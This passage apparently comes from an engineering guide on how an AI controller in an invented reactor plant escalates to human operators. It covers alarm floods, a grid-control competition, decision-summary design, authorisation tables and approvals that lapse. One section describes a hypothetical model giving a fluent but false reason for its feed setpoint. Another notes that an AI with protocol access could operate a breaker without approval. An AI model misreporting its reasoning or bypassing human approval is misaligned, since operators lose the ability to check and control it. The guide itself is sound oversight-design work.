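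Cutting the feed before consulting the operator also makes the remaining questions easier. At 70% feed the reactor is cooling, so the operator can find out what failed before deciding whether to keep running, cut further or stop. If the controller had asked first, the operator would have had to answer while the reactor was warming.

Other decisions in the same plant need other modes:

| Decision | Time limit | Mode | If nobody answers |
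|---|---|---|---|
| Start small feed cuts as dirt slowly blocks the cooler | About 45 minutes until the trip | Act unless vetoed within 5 minutes | The cuts start |
| Cut more than 10 points when only the temperature shows a fault | About 28 minutes to start | Wait for approval | Feed stays at 90%, and the reactor trips after about 32 minutes |
| Raise the feed after a repair | None | Wait for approval | Feed stays low |
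| Respond to a fault that no rule or simulation covers | Unknown | Hand over control | Feed stays within the ordinary limits, with the trip as a backup |

A veto period works well when the cooler is dirty, because the reactor warms by only about 0.2 K in five minutes and the operator may know that someone is about to clean the cooler.

If the fault is unconfirmed and the operator doesn't respond, the result is a trip. The owner may prefer that to letting one bad sensor allow a 40-point cut, but has to decide before the fault occurs. If the system asks for the extra cut at the start, the operator has about 27 minutes to respond.

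### How many interruptions an operator can handle

Each calculation so far has assumed that the operator is free to respond. If an AI controller escalates six times an hour and each case takes five minutes, escalations take up half of one operator's time. The operator also has to watch the rest of the plant, answer ordinary alarms and talk to people in the field.

Waiting times grow faster than the workload. If the escalations arrive at random, half of them come while the operator is still dealing with an earlier one, and the average wait is 2.5 minutes. At nine an hour, the operator is busy three-quarters of the time and the average wait is 7.5 minutes, longer than the 3.5 minutes that the request to cut the feed could wait.

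Two widely used alarm management documents, EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2, treat about one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable long-term average for one operator. Six escalations an hour would use up that allowance, leaving no room for ordinary alarms. ISA-18.2 calls more than ten alarms in ten minutes a flood.

In the 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The plant had been in trouble for about five hours, since a thunderstorm that morning, so the operators had much more time to respond than the alarm guidance recommends. But according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the number of alarms made their response less effective, and the control screens gave no overview of the process. The control system indicated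 that a control valve was open when it was shut. People also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

An AI controller could make such a flood worse. CISA lists false alarms from AI among the risks to industrial plants, because they add to the operator's mental load and can lead to further mistakes. In the invented plant, one cooling fault could set off the triggers for nearness to a limit, conflicting sensors and a used-up budget all at once. If each trigger sent its own message and each message took five minutes to handle, the operator would reach the third after ten minutes. The system should combine triggers that share a cause into one escalation, then update it as the situation changes. It should record routine reports that need no decision in a log.

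The controller can also take the current alarm rate into account. During an alarm flood, it should assume that nobody will answer in time and use only modes that leave the plant safe if the operator does not respond. Milford Haven is also a reason not to give the operator control over the threshold for abandoning a load reduction, because overloaded people may keep trying to save production for too long.

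### A competition in warning the operator

Power grids provide the most direct published test of whether software can warn a person before it fails. When a transmission line carries too much power for too long, it disconnects automatically. Its power then flows through other lines, which may overload in turn until part of the grid loses power. Since 2019, RTE, the French grid operator, has run competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network", in which learned and rule-based controllers, known as agents, try to prevent such blackouts on a simulated grid.

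Marot, Donnot and colleagues added alarms to the operator for the 2021 edition of the competition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021). About 100 participants entered agents, which ran part of a standard test grid in 24 week-long scenarios, acting every five minutes. The agents could switch lines, rearrange connections at substations or change how much the power stations produced. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day.

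#### The scoring rule

Running the grid cheaply and without blackouts counted for 70% of the score, and the alarms counted for 30%. The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget of points. Each alarm used one point, and an agent with less than one point could not send an alarm. The budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three.

For each scenario, the alarm score was:

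- 100 points if the grid survived.
- Up to 100 points if it failed but the agent had sent an alarm between 10 and 60 minutes earlier, with 35 minutes as the ideal.
- Minus 200 points if it failed without such an alarm.

Agents also had to name which of three areas the trouble would start in, and a wrong area cost them a third of the points. Marot and colleagues give this formula for a valid alarm:

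Score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| ÷ 25) × area factor

The published results don't fit the formula. For example, a warning 40 minutes ahead scored 64, but the formula gives 80 for the right area and about 54 for the wrong one. Squaring the fraction gives 64 for the wrong area and also reproduces every other valid score, so the competition probably penalised poor timing less than the formula suggests.

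Under the ten-minute cutoff, a late warning counts as no warning, because the operator would have no time to study the problem. The one-hour upper limit stops agents from earning points with vague early alarms. Most industrial triggers have no upper limit, although an alarm that comes hours before anyone needs to act can be as easy to ignore as a false one.

#### What the agents achieved

| Agent | Total | Running the grid | Alarms |
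|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. Xd_silly sent a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina before four. Under the squared version of the formula, only one of those nine alarms named the right area.

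In six of the seven missed failures, an alarm came only ten minutes ahead, too late to count. This often happened just after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. In the seventh, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and then had no budget for another. The budget could also make poor judgement look better. In two scenarios, both agents' last alarms were well timed partly because they had no points left to send more.

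The winner sent fewer alarms, 0.63 a day compared with SupremaciaChina's 0.78. It searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload and raised an alarm only if it found none. SupremaciaChina relied more on rules that reacted to any overload, combined with a learned estimate of whether an alarm was appropriate.

A further experiment shows why the winner's approach works better. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. They attached it to an agent that did nothing and to one that used simulation to choose corrective actions, and tested both on 24 other scenarios, all of which ended in failure:

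| Alarm rule | Valid alarms, agent that did nothing | Valid alarms, agent that acted |
|---|---|---|
| Line out and another overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Same, plus simulated loss of further lines | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

If the agent does nothing, an overload usually leads to failure, so a rule that raises an alarm on overload predicts failure well. A capable agent fixes many overloads, so the same rule raises unnecessary alarms for problems the agent can solve and misses more complicated ones that it can't. For a plant, this suggests basing the trigger on whether the controller's permitted actions are enough to fix the problem, because the reactor's temperature alone is a poor guide to when the controller needs help.

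An industrial plant shouldn't copy the hard limit on alarms, because earlier messages could use up the budget and block an urgent one. An attention budget is more useful in testing. If a controller regularly exceeds it, the designer should change the triggers or the limits before giving the controller more authority.

The competition also had no human operators to respond to the alarms, so its results measure how well the agents predicted their own failures, but not how often 35 minutes' warning would have been enough to save the grid.

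#### Later work

The 2023 edition replaced alarms about a coming failure with alerts, which an agent had to raise if it might not be able to cope with losing a line in the next hour. False alerts now directly reduce the score. In the scoring code of Grid2Op, the simulator behind the competitions, an agent that raises an alert before an attack and then survives it scores −1 by default. An example agent in Grid2Op (2023) simulates the loss of each vulnerable line and raises alerts for the worst cases.

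In a competition between agents that run a power grid, the French company Artelys' agent scored 61.13 for its alerts, while its two closest rivals scored 48.97 and 46.55. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that the agent came first overall, by 64.96 to 64.11. The runner-up scored higher on the other two measures, running the grid and using renewable energy, so the alerts decided the result. Van der Sar and colleagues list Artelys second in 2023, but the two accounts may refer to different rankings or editions.

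Control rooms have been more cautious. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools to reach a grid control room, which offers suggestions but leaves the operator in full control. Researchers have also begun to use language models for similar tasks. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes Grid-Agent, which looks for overloads and voltage problems, tests its corrections in an isolated simulation and can undo them before accepting a final plan. Testing and undoing plans in this way helps reveal that an agent has no workable answer while an operator still has time to find one.

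## Writing the decision summary

When the AI controller interrupts an operator, the operator usually has to decide from a few lines on a screen. These lines, called the decision summary, cover what is happening, what the system did or proposes, and the deadline for a decision. The wording matters most when the controller is wrong. Once a bad proposal has passed the validator, only the operator can still refuse it, and they need the right facts to do so.

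### What to include, and in what order

1. What is wrong, with the reading that shows it and how fast the reading is changing.
2. What the system has already done.
3. What it proposes, with the exact amount.
4. The deadline, as a clock time. "27 minutes left" is wrong by the time someone reads it ten minutes later.
5. What happens if nobody answers.
6. The main alternative. An operator in a hurry who sees only one option may check that it is acceptable without asking whether something else would be better.
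7. What is uncertain, such as two sensors that disagree.
8. How to refuse, and what the plant does after a refusal.

The second item matters even when the automation is working normally, as two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes a flight control function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In both crashes the sensor was faulty. The flight manual didn't mention MCAS and the pilots had no way to see that it was active, so they tried to counteract a system they didn't understand. Boeing had considered a warning light, but only for a failure of MCAS, not for its normal operation.

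The items should stay in the same order and place on the screen so that the operator can find the deadline without reading the rest. A language model should therefore not compose a new layout for every situation, though it could easily do so. *When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis based on a literature review and interviews with eight operators, recommends constrained, predictable changes to the screen.

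### A good message and a poor one

Take an unconfirmed cooling fault in the invented plant, where the temperature is rising but the cooling-water flow still reads normal. The controller may cut the feed by only 10 points and has to ask for the rest. Suppose heat removal falls to 1,500 kW at 14:00 and the controller starts cutting at once. At 14:01 the operator could receive this message:

> **Problem:** The reactor is warming, probably because cooling has partially failed. Its temperature was 0.7 K above normal at 14:01 and is rising by 0.7 K a minute.
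>
> **Action so far:** A feed cut has started and will reach 90% at 14:05.
>
> **Proposed action:** Cutting feed further, to 70%.
>
> **Alternative:** Stopping the reactor.
>
> **Uncertainty:** Cooling-water flow reads normal, so the temperature sensor may be wrong.
>
> **Answer needed by:** 14:28.
>
> **Without approval:** If you press REJECT or don't answer, feed will stay at 90% and the reactor will trip at about 14:32.

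The message has 71 words, which take about 20 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. A poor message about the same fault could be just as long:

> Attention! The AI has detected an anomalous thermal condition in the reactor and, after carefully analysing all available data, is 97% confident that the cooling system has degraded. Temperature is currently around 8 K above normal. To ensure safe and efficient operation, I recommend immediate action. A feed reduction is the optimal response, because it lowers heat generation while protecting production. Please confirm as soon as possible.
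>
> OK

The operator can't act sensibly on this message. "A feed reduction" could mean 5 points or 50. The operator can't tell from "as soon as possible" that there are 27 minutes in which someone could check the cooling pump or compare a second thermometer. The message also omits the feed cut already under way, so an operator who lowers the feed by hand may not know why it is falling faster than expected.

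The worst omission is the normal flow reading, which is the best clue that the temperature sensor might be wrong. The summary instead cites 97% confidence from the same model that made the proposal, which is not independent evidence. The only button is OK, which could mean "seen" or "approved", and the operator has no way to refuse.

### Filling in the values from plant data

The poor message also puts the reactor 8 K above normal, more than halfway to the trip, when the instruments show 0.7 K. A language model writes by predicting likely text. It usually copies a number from its input correctly, but nothing guarantees that, and a wrong number looks as convincing as a right one. Conventional software can copy a reading into a template exactly, so it should fill in nearly everything:

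| Part of the message | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Temperatures, flows and rates | Plant instruments |
| Actions already taken | Log of commands that reached the control loops |
| Proposed action | The command the validator accepted |
| Deadline and expected trip | The calculation of time available |
| Result of no answer or a refusal | The written rules for the interrupt mode |
| Alternative | A list that engineers prepared for each fault |
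| Uncertainty | Automatic comparison of sensors and predictions |
| Name of the fault | The language model, choosing from a fixed list where possible |

The summary's description of the proposed action should match the command the plant will carry out. Suppose the model writes "cut feed to 70%" but its command would cut the feed to 60%. The validator might accept 60% as safe, and the plant would then cut the feed further than the operator approved. To prevent this, the software should generate the description from the command itself, and the operator's approval should cover only that command.

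Readings also go out of date. By 14:10 the reactor is about 5 K above normal. A template can refresh the readings and mark any change in the deadline, but a paragraph a model wrote at 14:01 still contains the old figures.

### Why a model's stated reason may not be the real one

The good message gives no reason for choosing 70%. Operators may want one, and a language model can quickly write a fluent explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe the calculation that led to the choice. Researchers have shown this by planting hints in the questions they give to models. A hint can change a model's answer while the written explanation omits the hint and gives other reasons.

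In the invented plant, suppose every example in the controller's prompt ends at 70% feed, and the model outputs 70% by imitation. If the operator asks why, the model may generate the plausible but false explanation that 70% is the highest feed the remaining cooling can support. The remaining 1,500 kW of cooling can support 75%. The validator accepts the cut because 70% is safe, but it doesn't check the explanation. An operator who believed the explanation would wrongly rule out a cut to 75%, which would also stop the warming and lose less production.

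Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the model's stated reason for choosing 70% feed is that cooling had fallen to 1,500 kW, they can repeat the case on a simulator with 1,700 kW, enough for 85% feed. If the model proposes 70% again, the amount of cooling probably didn't determine its choice.

Nobody has time for such tests during an emergency, so the live message should give evidence that ordinary software can check, such as readings, limits and the simulated result of the action. If the message also includes a reason written by the model, the screen should label it as model-written and keep it separate from the measured values.

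Another option is to use a model whose workings people can follow. Skraaning and colleagues report that explainable AI researchers distinguish models that are interpretable by design from opaque ones, which need an explanation afterwards. With an interpretable model, the displayed reason can come from the same calculation that produced the choice.

### A control-room test of AI suggestions

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an assistant that combines both kinds of model. Its interpretable part is an influence diagram, a chart that links possible actions, plant conditions and consequences through probabilities and costs. For each action, the diagram calculates:

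Expected value = sum over possible faults of (value of the outcome × probability of the fault, given the readings)

The diagram recommends the action with the highest expected value, but it works with ranges rather than exact settings. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), another paper on the same experiment, gives an example in which the diagram recommends a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. An opaque model trained by reinforcement learning then suggests 5.6. The operator sees the exact value only if it falls inside the diagram's range, and otherwise sees just the range. A designer could treat numbers from a language model in the same way.

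The participants, graduate students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. All had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. About half also had a suggestion box that showed the likely cause, a shortened procedure and, where needed, a value to set. The paper reports 47 students, but its groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

| Measure | Students with the suggestion box, compared with the others |
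|---|---|
| Time to first action and to recovery | Shorter |
| Accuracy of control actions | Higher |
| Final consequences for the plant | About the same |
| Awareness, from questions during the scenario | Lower |
| Awareness, from self-ratings afterwards | No significant difference |
| Overall workload, from self-ratings | No significant difference, but less frustration |

The abstract by Abbas and colleagues reports that the assistant increased situational awareness, but their results show a decrease. The second paper suggests that operators may come to depend too much on the guidance. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this, because students with the suggestion box concentrated on it rather than on the procedures during critical alarms.

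The assistant also helped the students less in the scenario with an overload of alarms, where those with the suggestion box were less accurate and rated their workload higher than in the simpler scenarios. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a complex situation can make it hard to follow exact recommendations. A message that gives the operator a single decision to make therefore suits an emergency better than one that requires them to keep adjusting a value.

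More basically, the experiment can't show how often participants would have accepted a wrong suggestion, which is what a plant owner most needs to know. The researchers treated the assistant's suggestions as the best possible, so following them closely counted as correct. The participants were also students with little control-room experience.

### How much explanation helps

Other experiments have varied how much a system discloses about itself. Many use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for military command and control. The first of its three levels covers the system's goals and actions, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts. The good message for the reactor covers the first level and part of the third, but leaves out the reasoning.

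Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested all three levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Each participant commanded several unmanned vehicles and received a top recommended plan and a backup for every mission. According to Skraaning and colleagues, disclosure raised trust only in certain blocks of the data, and the experiment did not report participants' situation awareness.

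Two related experiments added the system's uncertainty to the display. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that this did not raise trust any further, and that greater transparency need not increase workload. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance improved and reliance on key parts of the interface rose, although the interface seemed to become less usable. This somewhat supports including uncertainty in the summary, even if operators find the screen less pleasant.

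Across the experiments on Chen's model, Skraaning and colleagues found the strongest evidence for better task performance and trust, but even that evidence was inconsistent. Gains in awareness were rare and small. The experiments are hard to compare because different designers put the same information at different levels of the model. Skraaning and colleagues recommend that experiments include a control group with no added disclosure.

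The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* is somewhat more favourable. Across 17 controlled experiments, it finds an overall trend towards a benefit, but the results vary with the task, the type of system and how well designers fitted the extra information into the main display.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three nuclear industry experiments that tested the idea in conditions closer to a process plant. Transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the third experiment found no benefit when it took over the steps of a procedure. Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment in the same research programme, in which detailed disclosure overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks.

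An AI controller that plans and carries out a response is more like the procedure automation than the component automation, so designers shouldn't assume that showing more of its workings will help.

### Whether explanations make people accept too much

Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. An explanation can help an operator find a mistake, but it can also make a mistaken proposal more persuasive. Invented figures for 100 proposals, 90 of them right, show how an average can hide the difference:

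| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted, out of 90 | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 85 | 89 |

With the explanations, operators make a larger share of correct decisions, but they now accept nearly every wrong proposal. Researchers who reported only average performance or trust would consider this a success. The useful measure is how often people accept wrong proposals, which researchers can find only by including wrong proposals in the experiment.

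Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring whether operators rely on a system. In the control-room experiment, Abbas and colleagues compared two students. The one who gave the assistant the higher trust score had largely ignored its suggestions, relied on the written procedures and failed to handle the fault. The researchers suspect that this student expected following the assistant to give a better result. A single case proves little, but it shows that an operator can trust a system without relying on it.

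Including evidence against the proposal in the message can make operators less likely to accept it uncritically. An operator who reads that the cooling-water flow is normal, for example, has something specific to check. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't identify a reading to check, and people will probably stop noticing it after a few weeks.

There is even less evidence on language-model assistants. Havtil, Norway's safety regulator for the offshore industry, describes 2026 research from the Norwegian Research Centre on three "what if" scenarios in drilling. In one, a language model produces a drilling plan with errors, and people misuse the plan because they don't understand the model's limitations. Öberg asked working operators what they needed and tested her design principles in a workshop with six designers, but left functional prototypes and realistic trials to future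 work. The case for letting a language model write more than a few words of an emergency message is weak until someone runs such trials with working operators.

### Short messages with detail underneath

Short messages suit busy operators. During the alarm flood at Milford Haven, an alarm arrived every 2.4 seconds. At that rate, about nine more would arrive in the 20 seconds it takes to read the good message, and about 50 in the two minutes it takes to read a 400-word explanation.

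The argument for a fuller message is that whoever shortens it may leave out the wrong things. Öberg describes a conflict in control-room screens generally, where too much information burdens the operator but filtering too aggressively can keep the operator from understanding the wider process. The poor message for the reactor shows that an omission can change the decision.

Layers resolve part of this conflict. The invented plant could use three:

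| Layer | Contents | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The eight items | The operator, straight away |
| Evidence | Graphs of temperature and flow, predicted temperature with and without the cut, rejected proposals | The operator or supervisor, if there is time |
| Full record | The complete decision trace, including the model's version and input | Engineers, after the event |

Havtil reports that operators need to see what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while supervisors need to understand its limitations. A shift supervisor might therefore open the evidence layer first to find out whether anyone has tested the controller on this kind of fault.

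Skraaning and colleagues describe a similar compromise, which they call "attainable comprehension". Operators should be able to work out a simplified justification for an opaque system's decisions without understanding everything inside it. In the reactor's evidence layer, a graph could show the temperature levelling off after a cut to 70% but reaching the trip point at 90%. The operator could then judge the proposal without relying on the model's account of its reasoning.

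A workable rule is to include every fact that could reverse the decision, however short the summary has to be. The normal flow reading belongs there because it might lead the operator to refuse the cut. The cooling pump's maintenance history can usually go in the evidence layer, unless someone worked on the pump that morning.

Layers of detail beneath the summary help only if the operator opens them. An operator who finds the summary convincing has little reason to look further, and the students concentrated on the suggestion box, which suggests that this is common. Operators under heavy workload may still check, but checking delays their response. Abbas and colleagues looked more closely at four students who had the suggestion box. During the alarm overload, these students opened more procedures and took longer to act.

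Control rooms use overview displays to give a quick picture of the whole plant, but the effects of these displays on human performance are scarcely documented, according to *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024). The designer can partly make up for this limited guidance by keeping one graph permanently beside the summary, so that the operator sees the temperature and the cooling-water flow together without having to ask for them.

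## Deciding who may authorise which action

A clear decision summary is of little use to an operator who isn't entitled to approve the action. An authorisation is a recorded permission by a named role for a specific action in a specific plant state. One person can reasonably approve a feed cut, but bypassing an interlock removes a protection that others on the site rely on, so it needs approval from someone who knows what the interlock is for. The plant's owner has to decide before an emergency who can give each authorisation, because people who are unsure of their authority lose time checking it.

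### An authorisation table for the invented plant

Suppose the example plant has an operator at the screen, a shift supervisor, a safety engineer responsible for the interlocks and trips, and a plant manager. The engineer and the manager are on call at night.

| Action | AI controller | Operator | Shift supervisor | Safety engineer and plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce feed | Alone within its limits, otherwise asks | Alone | Alone | Not needed |
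| Restore feed | Asks | Approves | Approves | Not needed |
| Shut down | Asks | Alone | Alone | Not needed |
| Restart | No access | Requests it and carries it out | Approves after a separate check | Engineer must agree if nobody knows why the reactor stopped |
| Bypass an interlock | No access | Requests it | Approves jointly with the engineer | Engineer approves jointly with the supervisor |
| Widen the AI controller's limits | No access | May only tighten them | May only tighten them | Both must approve, and never during an emergency |

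The last row covers widening the limit, which differs from approving one large action. If the controller needs a cut of 25 points and its limit is 10, the operator can approve the other 15 for this fault, and the limit stays at 10. Widening the limit would permit the larger cut on every later shift, including shifts when the downstream unit can't absorb it. The wider limits for a cooling fault don't break this rule, because the engineer and the manager approved them in advance and they take effect when two measurements confirm the fault.

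Each row of the table also needs a deputy, because the named person will sometimes be unavailable, and a default that applies when neither can be reached. For example, if an operator wants to bypass an interlock at three in the morning and can't reach the safety engineer or the deputy, the interlock stays in force, even if the reactor has to stop as a result.

### Why stopping should need less permission than starting

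Requiring a second approver has opposite effects on a stop and on a restart. Suppose the plant can reach any given person in time 9 times out of 10, and each person independently overlooks a dangerous condition 1 time in 10.

| | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent stop that comes too late | 10 in 100 | 19 in 100 |
| Dangerous restart that goes ahead | 10 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If an urgent stop requires approval from both the operator and the supervisor, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of being available, the chance that both are available is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Requiring both to approve a restart makes a dangerous restart less likely, because both would have to miss the problem. If each independently has a 0.1 chance of missing it, the chance that both do is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Waiting for the second person before a restart usually loses only output, since the reactor is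 already stopped. Either person should therefore be able to stop the reactor, even if the other disagrees, and either should be able to prevent a restart.

The benefit for restarts depends on the operator and supervisor checking independently. If the supervisor follows the operator's judgement half the time, the pair lets through 5.5 in 100 dangerous restarts instead of 1. The supervisor should therefore look at the instruments and the repair record before seeing the operator's conclusion.

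Although stopping the reactor should be easy, the reduce-only rule allows the AI controller to cut the feed but not shut the reactor down. A faulty sensor could mislead the controller every few minutes, while an operator can notice that the same alarm was false an hour ago. Making the reactor easy to stop also makes it easier for an intruder to halt production. The plant can limit this risk by accepting a one-person stop only from the control room and the plant floor, and by requiring more proof of identity for stop requests from an outside network.

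### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The argument above applies only where a stopped plant is safer than a running one. A ship's engine in a narrow channel and a hospital's cooling plant are exceptions. For such equipment, the easiest action to authorise should be the one that leads to the safest state, which may mean reducing the load or switching to standby equipment. The person who can see the consequences of an action should have the authority to approve it. An engineer watching oil pressure may not know how close the ship is to the rocks, so the bridge needs a say before the engine is stopped, unless the engine is about to destroy itself.

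In the invented plant, "stop" is too vague to authorise. It is safe to stop the feed while the stirrer and cooling keep running. Cutting power to the whole unit would also stop the cooling pump, and any unreacted material in the vessel would keep producing heat. Engineers should design a stopping sequence for each kind of fault, and the operator's permission to act alone should cover those sequences. Any other way of stopping should be listed in the table as a separate action with its own approver.

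Some stops, such as dumping a batch or cutting through a drill pipe, also destroy something and can't be undone. If such a stop is urgent, the people on shift should be allowed to order it without a manager's approval, even though a company may be tempted to require it. The owner should write down the conditions that justify the action and train those people to recognise them.

### Deepwater Horizon and Piper Alpha

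The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had an emergency disconnect system meant to cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the rig. On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The US Coast Guard reported in 2011 that the offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the captain when it was under way or in an emergency. After the explosions, authority did not pass to the captain at once, and he asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect. The Coast Guard concluded that this confusion over command may have affected the decision to disconnect.

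Witnesses remembered the exchange on the bridge differently. The subsea supervisor, who looked after the seabed equipment, testified that he pressed the disconnect button even though the captain told him they were not disconnecting. He pressed it about seven minutes after the first explosion. The rig stayed connected, probably because the explosions had already damaged the cables to the seabed equipment, so quicker permission after the explosions would probably have changed little. The better opportunity was in the minutes between mud spilling onto the drill floor and the first explosion, when the crew could still have sent the command over undamaged cables.

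In an authorisation table, the emergency that calls for an action should not also change who may order it. If authority has to pass from one person to another, both should be able to order a stop during the transfer.

An explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a fire on 6 July 1988 that killed 167 people. The people who needed to stop production were on two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, which sent oil into the same pipeline network. Both platforms went on producing after the first explosion, Claymore for roughly an hour, which kept up the pressure driving oil from the damaged pipework into the fire. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found the managers of both platforms ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own.

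Accounts of the disaster differ on whether those managers lacked the authority to stop or had it and hesitated to use it, so the remedy has to cover both. The table should state explicitly that the person on shift may stop without phoning anyone, and the company has to accept occasional unnecessary stops without punishing the person who ordered them. If the invented reactor receives its feed from another unit, the operator of that unit needs the same permission to stop sending it.

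### What makes an approval valid

A valid approval needs a named identity. Control rooms often leave one shared account logged in for a whole shift so that operators don't have to type a password during an alarm, but the log then can't show who approved a restart. A badge reader beside the screen solves most of this, since the operator can tap a card to approve an action and can stop the process without one. The AI controller also needs its own identity, because otherwise an investigator might mistake a feed cut made by the controller for one made by the operator. CISA advises owners to log AI decisions under an identity distinct from the usual machine and user identifiers.

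For two-person approval, the software has to check that the two identities belong to different people and that each holds a role in the table. It should also show both people the same command. If the supervisor approves "restart the reactor" over the phone while the operator's screen proposes a restart at 80% feed, they have approved different commands.

#### Select-before-operate

Electricity companies have long used a two-step command to avoid switching the wrong equipment. Two common utility protocols, DNP3 and IEC 61850, offer it under the name select-before-operate:

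1. The control software sends a "select" message that names the device and the intended operation, such as opening a particular circuit breaker.
2. The controller at the substation checks that it can carry out the operation, confirms the selection and starts a timer. The breaker doesn't move.
3. The control software sends an "operate" message with the same details.
4. The breaker opens only if the second message matches the first and arrives before the timer runs out. Otherwise the selection lapses.

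Select-before-operate control requires one message to select a device and a second to operate it. This protects against a corrupted message or a command to the wrong device, but it doesn't show that a person approved the action, because one program can send both messages within a fraction of a second. An AI controller with access to the protocol could select and operate a breaker without anyone noticing the pause between the two messages.

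The protocols generally expect the select and operate messages to come from the same sender, and IEC 61850 reserves a selected device for the client that selected it. The AI controller should therefore send its proposal to a gateway, which sends both messages only after the operator approves, instead of selecting the device itself and leaving the operator to operate it. The validator described earlier is well suited to act as this gateway.

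#### Approvals that expire and approvals that lapse

An approval is a judgement about the plant at one moment, so it has to end. Suppose that a cooling fault has brought the invented reactor down to 70% feed. A fitter repairs the pump at 15:00, and the cooling can again remove 2,000 kW. The operator approves a return to full feed, provided that the pump first runs steadily for 30 minutes. The record could look like this:

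| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Raise feed from 70% to 100%, at 2 points a minute |
| Approved by | Named operator, 15:00 |
| May start | Between 15:30 and 15:45 |
| Lapses if | Cooling capacity falls below 2,000 kW, the reactor is more than 1 K above normal, a new fault appears, or the operator's shift ends |
| Uses | Once |

The time limit alone wouldn't be enough. If the pump weakened at 15:20 and the cooling fell back to 1,500 kW, the approval would still be in date at 15:30. The feed would pass 75% two and a half minutes later, and from then on the reactor would make more heat than the cooling removed:

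Surplus when feed reaches 100% = 2,000 − 1,500 = 500 kW

Warming during the rest of the ramp = average of 250 kW × 750 seconds ÷ 40,000 = about 4.7 K

Time from full feed to the trip = (15 − 4.7) ÷ 0.75 = about 14 minutes

The reactor would trip at about 15:59, and the action that caused the trip would still have a valid approval. The validator might stop the ramp, but only if its estimate of the cooling was up to date. Under the lapse rule, the approval ends at 15:20 and the operator has to review the ramp again. The software should keep checking the same conditions during the ramp. If the pump weakens when the feed has reached 85%, the reactor is making 200 kW too much heat, and the controller should stop raising the feed and may lower it again within its limits.

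A rule for when approvals lapse can also be too strict. An operator might approve a deeper feed cut because the reactor is warming. If that approval lapsed whenever the temperature rose another degree, it would end just as the cut became more necessary. An approval to reduce load should therefore remain valid if the fault that prompted it worsens, while an approval to raise load should lapse.

If an interlock returned to service automatically when its bypass expired, it could stop the reactor unnecessarily while a technician was still testing the sensor. Letting the bypass continue would leave the reactor without a protection that everyone believed was working. The software should warn the supervisor half an hour before the bypass ends. If nobody renews it, the interlock should return to service, and the owner accepts the risk of a false stop.

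### When the approver misses the error

These systems can record that a person approved an action, but the person may not have understood it. Human factors researchers use the term "management by consent" for a mode in which automation waits for a person's approval before acting. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots could make informed decisions in this mode.

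Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances, which are instructions about route, height or speed. Each descent contained a different planted conflict. In some, the clearance contained goals that couldn't all be met. In others, the aircraft's automation carried out a sound clearance inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the proposed action or intervene.

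The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

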